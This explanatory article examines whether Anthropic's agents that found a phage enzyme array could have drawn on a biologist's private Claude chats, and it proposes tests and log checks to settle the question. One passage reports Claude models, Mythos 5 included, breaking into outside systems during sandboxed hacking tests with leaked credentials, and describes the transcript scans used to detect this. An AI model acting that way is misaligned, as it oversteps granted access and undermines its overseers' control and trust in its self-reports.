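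Models can be surprisingly good at this kind of inference. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) describes how Claude recognized a writer from a short passage she had not published. She writes a lot in public, so Claude could presumably match her style. In another test, Claude could not identify who wrote a private message but suggested two people from the same circle who had published more. A model could likewise use Mestre's published surveys to make good guesses about his unpublished work.

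The questions should therefore cover many small details, such as which phages the drafts list or where the team decided a repeat unit begins. Mestre could write 20 multiple-choice questions, each with the real answer and nine invented ones. A model that guessed at random would get two right on average, and eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests. The wording must not hint at the answer, because a determined tester can get a language model to produce almost any text.

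A good biologist would also beat random guesses, so the tester could compare the model's answers with those of an older model, such as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic finished training before November 2025. But Mythos 5 is probably better at biology than Opus 4, so the tester also needs a second set of questions, about equally obscure unpublished findings from a laboratory that has never used Claude.

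| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 does no better than Opus 4 on either set | Mythos 5 can't recall the details, at least when asked this way |
| Mythos 5 does better on both sets by about the same amount | Mythos 5 is better at biology |
| Mythos 5 does clearly better only on the questions about Mestre's work | Something about his work entered its training data |

The third result would be strong evidence, but it would not show how the information got into the model. The source could be Mestre's chats, a colleague's chats, or a conference poster put online. The result also would not show that the information influenced the search, since a model can contain information without using it. But Anthropic would then have to explain where the details came from.

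A failure to answer would be weaker evidence. If the tester asked each question many times in different words and Mythos 5 did no better than Opus 4, Mythos 5 probably did not know the finding as a fact. It could still lean slightly toward the finding in a way that never shows up in an answer.

To look for a leaning, someone would have to watch what agents do. They could give agents many unfamiliar phage enzymes without the surrounding DNA and count how often the agents request more of it for each enzyme. If Mythos 5 did so unusually often for ART's enzyme and older models didn't, that would suggest it had learned something about this enzyme family.

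Anthropic could also run the experiment in reverse, with Mestre's permission. It could take a model that had never seen his drafts, train a copy of it on them, and have both versions repeat the search many times. If the copy found ART no more often than the original, even after training on the drafts several times, it would be hard to argue that a few chats had led the model to the finding. If the copy found ART much more often, that would show only that the drafts could have helped.

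Neither Mestre nor Anthropic appears to have published a test of this kind. Mestre could run the multiple-choice version, since he has the drafts and Fable 5 is publicly available.

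## Whether retrieval or company staff could have carried the material

Mestre's description of the array could have helped the agents even if Mythos 5 had never trained on it. An agent might have opened one of his files during the search run, or someone at Anthropic might have read about the array and steered the search towards it.

### Files in Mestre's account

Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that he had given Claude access to his team's Google Drive and Slack messages. But each conversation runs separately, so by default nothing Claude read for him would carry over to another chat, except through training.

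Some features let Claude use text from earlier chats or stored files. Claude can search a user's past chats, and with memory it keeps notes on them that are added to later chats. A project holds files and instructions that Claude can consult in any chat inside it. These features work within an account, so a scientist at Anthropic who starts a chat gets their own notes and files, not Mestre's. Colleagues on a business or university plan can share a project with each other, but not with Anthropic's laboratory.

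The Drive and Slack connections have the same limit. Mestre's permission let Claude fetch files for his own chats, but it did not give other people's Claude sessions access to the team's Drive.

Even colleagues can't freely read each other's chats. On Claude's Team plan, according to Mustoe (2026), administrators see only usage data. Only the Primary Owner can export the text of members' chats, and the export leaves an audit record. If Mestre's account was on such a plan, the Primary Owner could have exported his drafts, but that alone would not have given them to Anthropic's agents.

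An agent could have opened his files only if Anthropic had connected the search to customers' data, which a survey of proteins doesn't need, or if a fault had broken the separation between accounts. In March 2023, for example, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. But a random fault would have had to expose one particular account, out of millions, to one of 949 sessions.

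Agents can also gain access that their operators didn't intend. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. In one of them, Mythos 5, the model behind the ART search, used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database during a hacking exercise. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and an agent surveying enzymes would have had little reason to break into a customer's account and nothing to indicate whose account to try. Still, the incidents are a good reason to check what the ART agents opened, not just what they had permission to open.

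The session logs should show whether the agents opened the material. A program could use them to list every file and web address the agents opened. The list should be based on the recorded actions rather than the agents' explanations, because Anthropic admitted that its first account of the hacking incidents had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

### Private work that ends up on the web

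Mestre's work would have been much easier for an agent to find if some of it was already public. The agent that reported ART searched the literature only after noticing the repeats, but an agent earlier in the run could have found a page about it and passed on the idea.

Researchers can publish private work by accident, for example by sharing a link to a Claude chat. Anyone with the link can read the chat, and if somebody posts the link on a public page, a search engine may find it. In 2025 Google's results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link.

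Code is another risk, and Mestre's team used Claude to write a lot of it. Many biologists keep scripts on GitHub, where a collection of code can be private or public. Someone who makes a collection public to accompany one paper may forget that it also contains scripts for the next. A deleted file stays in the collection's history. A comment about counting the repeats beside a jumbotron gene would reveal most of the idea.

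A preprint about other enzymes might include the jumbotrons in a supplementary table. Universities often put doctoral theses in public repositories, sometimes after a delay, and the abstract may appear before the full text.

None of this is known to have happened to Mestre's material. He says the team has published nothing on the system, and Anthropic says it knows of no published work describing it. Both could be unaware of a page published by accident. Anthropic has an obvious reason to look for such a page, but it has not pointed to one. If the agents had learned about the array from a public page, the dispute would be about citation instead of private conversations, which would be much easier for the company to deal with.

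An accidental copy could also have entered the training data. If it was online before the January 2026 cutoff, Anthropic might have collected it, and the session logs would contain no trace of it. The company could truthfully say that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, because the text would have come from a website rather than Mestre's account.

Mestre and his colleagues can check most of this themselves by looking through the chats they have shared, the settings and history of their code repositories, and the deposit dates of any theses. Web archives, which keep dated copies of pages, might show whether a page was public before the search.

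### Who at Anthropic can read a chat

Staff could have carried the idea only if someone at Anthropic had read about the array and then influenced the search, directly or by telling a colleague.

Anthropic says its employees cannot access consumers' conversations by default. It lists two exceptions, for feedback and for enforcing its rules. Anthropic's help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds a third, for chats that users allow the company to train on. Employees can also learn about chats indirectly through Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in how people use Claude.

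| Who | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Designated Trust & Safety staff | The conversation | When they need it to enforce the usage policy |
| Staff who handle feedback | The conversation | When the user agrees to share it as feedback |
| A small number of model-training staff | The conversation, without the link to the user's ID | When the user allows training |
| Staff who use Clio for research | Patterns across many users | During research on how people use Claude |
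| A small number of authorized staff | Clio results that they can trace to an account | During safety work |

Model-training staff's access to users' chats matters most here, because Anthropic put biology training and laboratory experiments in a single team. Someone on that team could plausibly be in the small group that may read those chats. Anthropic has denied this for its "molecular biology team". The denial rules out the most direct route from Mestre's chats to the people behind ART if that name means the whole team. If it means only the laboratory scientists, a colleague who prepares biology training could still have had access.

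The chats that model-training staff read have no user ID, so an employee could have read a paragraph about repeats in jumbo phages without knowing who wrote it. That employee could later honestly deny having seen Mestre's work.

Anthropic would also have had to keep the chats until someone read them. How long it keeps them depends mainly on whether the user allows training, but Anonyome's *Claude privacy*, a guide from a company that sells privacy software, adds that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The 30-day period for users who refuse training can't apply to chats Mestre could still open, because Anthropic has to store those to show them to him. So a chat from late 2025 may well have been on the company's servers when it formed the ART team in spring 2026, whatever his training setting.

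Trust & Safety staff could have seen his drafts if a filter for dangerous biology had flagged them. A reviewer would then have had to notice the array, which has nothing to do with safety, and mention it to someone planning the search. That would have broken the rule that reviewers see chats only on a need-to-know basis. This is possible, but there is no evidence that it happened.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention Now Includes Storing Data* (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan for a system in which enterprise customers store their own data and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic announced the system in September 2026 for release later that fall, too late to affect the ART search.

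### Summaries, and how far the denial reaches

Clio is unlikely to have carried the material, at least in the version Anthropic uses for research. That version removes private details and reports a pattern only if it comes from a sufficiently varied group of users. It might report that biologists ask Claude about phage genomes, but it should not report an array beside one enzyme, discussed by a single team in Copenhagen.

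A summary could still have influenced the choice of topic. If it showed that many biologists were asking about bacterial reverse transcriptases, Anthropic's scientists might have thought the enzymes worth searching for. But they had other good reasons to choose these enzymes, and learning that a topic is popular is very different from learning about a specific 200-letter repeat.

Authorized staff can trace results from the safety version of Clio to individual accounts, so those results could be more specific. But they would presumably concern signs of misuse, and few people can see them.

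Anthropic's denial, taken literally, covers none of this. As Bot Mutiny reports it, the claim about access concerns only the molecular biology team, which leaves out summaries and employees on other teams. It is also in the present tense, so it doesn't strictly cover the months when the scientists were planning the search. This is probably reading too much into a short press statement, since a spokesperson who heard a question about the biologists would naturally answer about them. But Anthropic has had a chance to be more exact, and Recul reports that it did not respond when CNN emailed for comment in October.

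A simpler reason to doubt that staff carried the idea is that a biologist who already knew about the array could have gone straight to the right viruses, without 949 agent sessions. Someone who wanted Claude to appear to find the array would have had to plant a hint, and neither published paraphrase of the opening brief contains one. An unconscious nudge is harder to rule out, because a person can half-remember an idea and believe it is their own.

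### What access logs could show

Anthropic already gives some business customers a record of when its employees look at their data, according to its *Access Transparency*. Each time an employee views a covered message, the customer receives an entry with the time, the employee's department and a reason, which must be either a safety review or an incident. The entry identifies the message but not the employee.

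With such a log, Mestre could see whether anyone had opened the chats that described the array. An entry from the molecular biology team would contradict the denial. If the log covered the whole period and had no entries for those chats, that would be strong evidence that no employee had read them there. It would not rule out automated processing, such as a Clio run, which Anthropic doesn't record in this log.

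Mestre almost certainly has no log of this kind. The feature covers some uses of Anthropic's API, including Claude Code when run with an API key. It excludes the Free, Pro and Max plans and Claude for Work. Eligible customers must also request it, and coverage is reliable only from the day it starts.

Anthropic may keep an internal version for consumer chats, since it promises strict controls on who can open them. As an EU resident, Mestre could ask for the relevant parts. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people can ask when and why someone consulted their personal data, though they usually can't learn which employee did.

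An internal log could still miss the most important case, because an employee who trains models may have read a copy that was no longer linked to Mestre's account. Anthropic could find such a copy only by searching for its content.

### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has already searched the content of a very large number of transcripts, though apparently not customers' chats. It described the scan in its assessment of the hacking incidents, which *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) says was published on 9 September 2026. The transcripts came from the company's red team (staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities), evaluations, training environments, and subagents (agents started by other agents). Anthropic ends that list with "and more", so it is unclear what else was scanned, but nothing in the description suggests user conversations.

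The scan is therefore not evidence that Anthropic reads through customers' chats, and it did not check whether Mestre's drafts had reached anyone. It does show that searching for them would be practical. A program first searched all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

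The same method could work for the array. A program could find every text that mentions reverse transcriptases near repeats, and Claude could then read the matches to see which describe ART's arrangement. A search of Mestre's own account, if he agreed to it, would be tiny by comparison. Searching the copies without user IDs would be a larger job and raise privacy questions about other users' chats.

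A search that found nothing would be only as reliable as the choice of what to search. Anthropic's first scan for hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company found that set, and a fourth incident in it, only while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

A search of transcripts also wouldn't find a remark that one employee made to another. Somebody would have to interview the people who planned the enzyme search. Anthropic has agreed to something similar for the hacking incidents. Its agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information.
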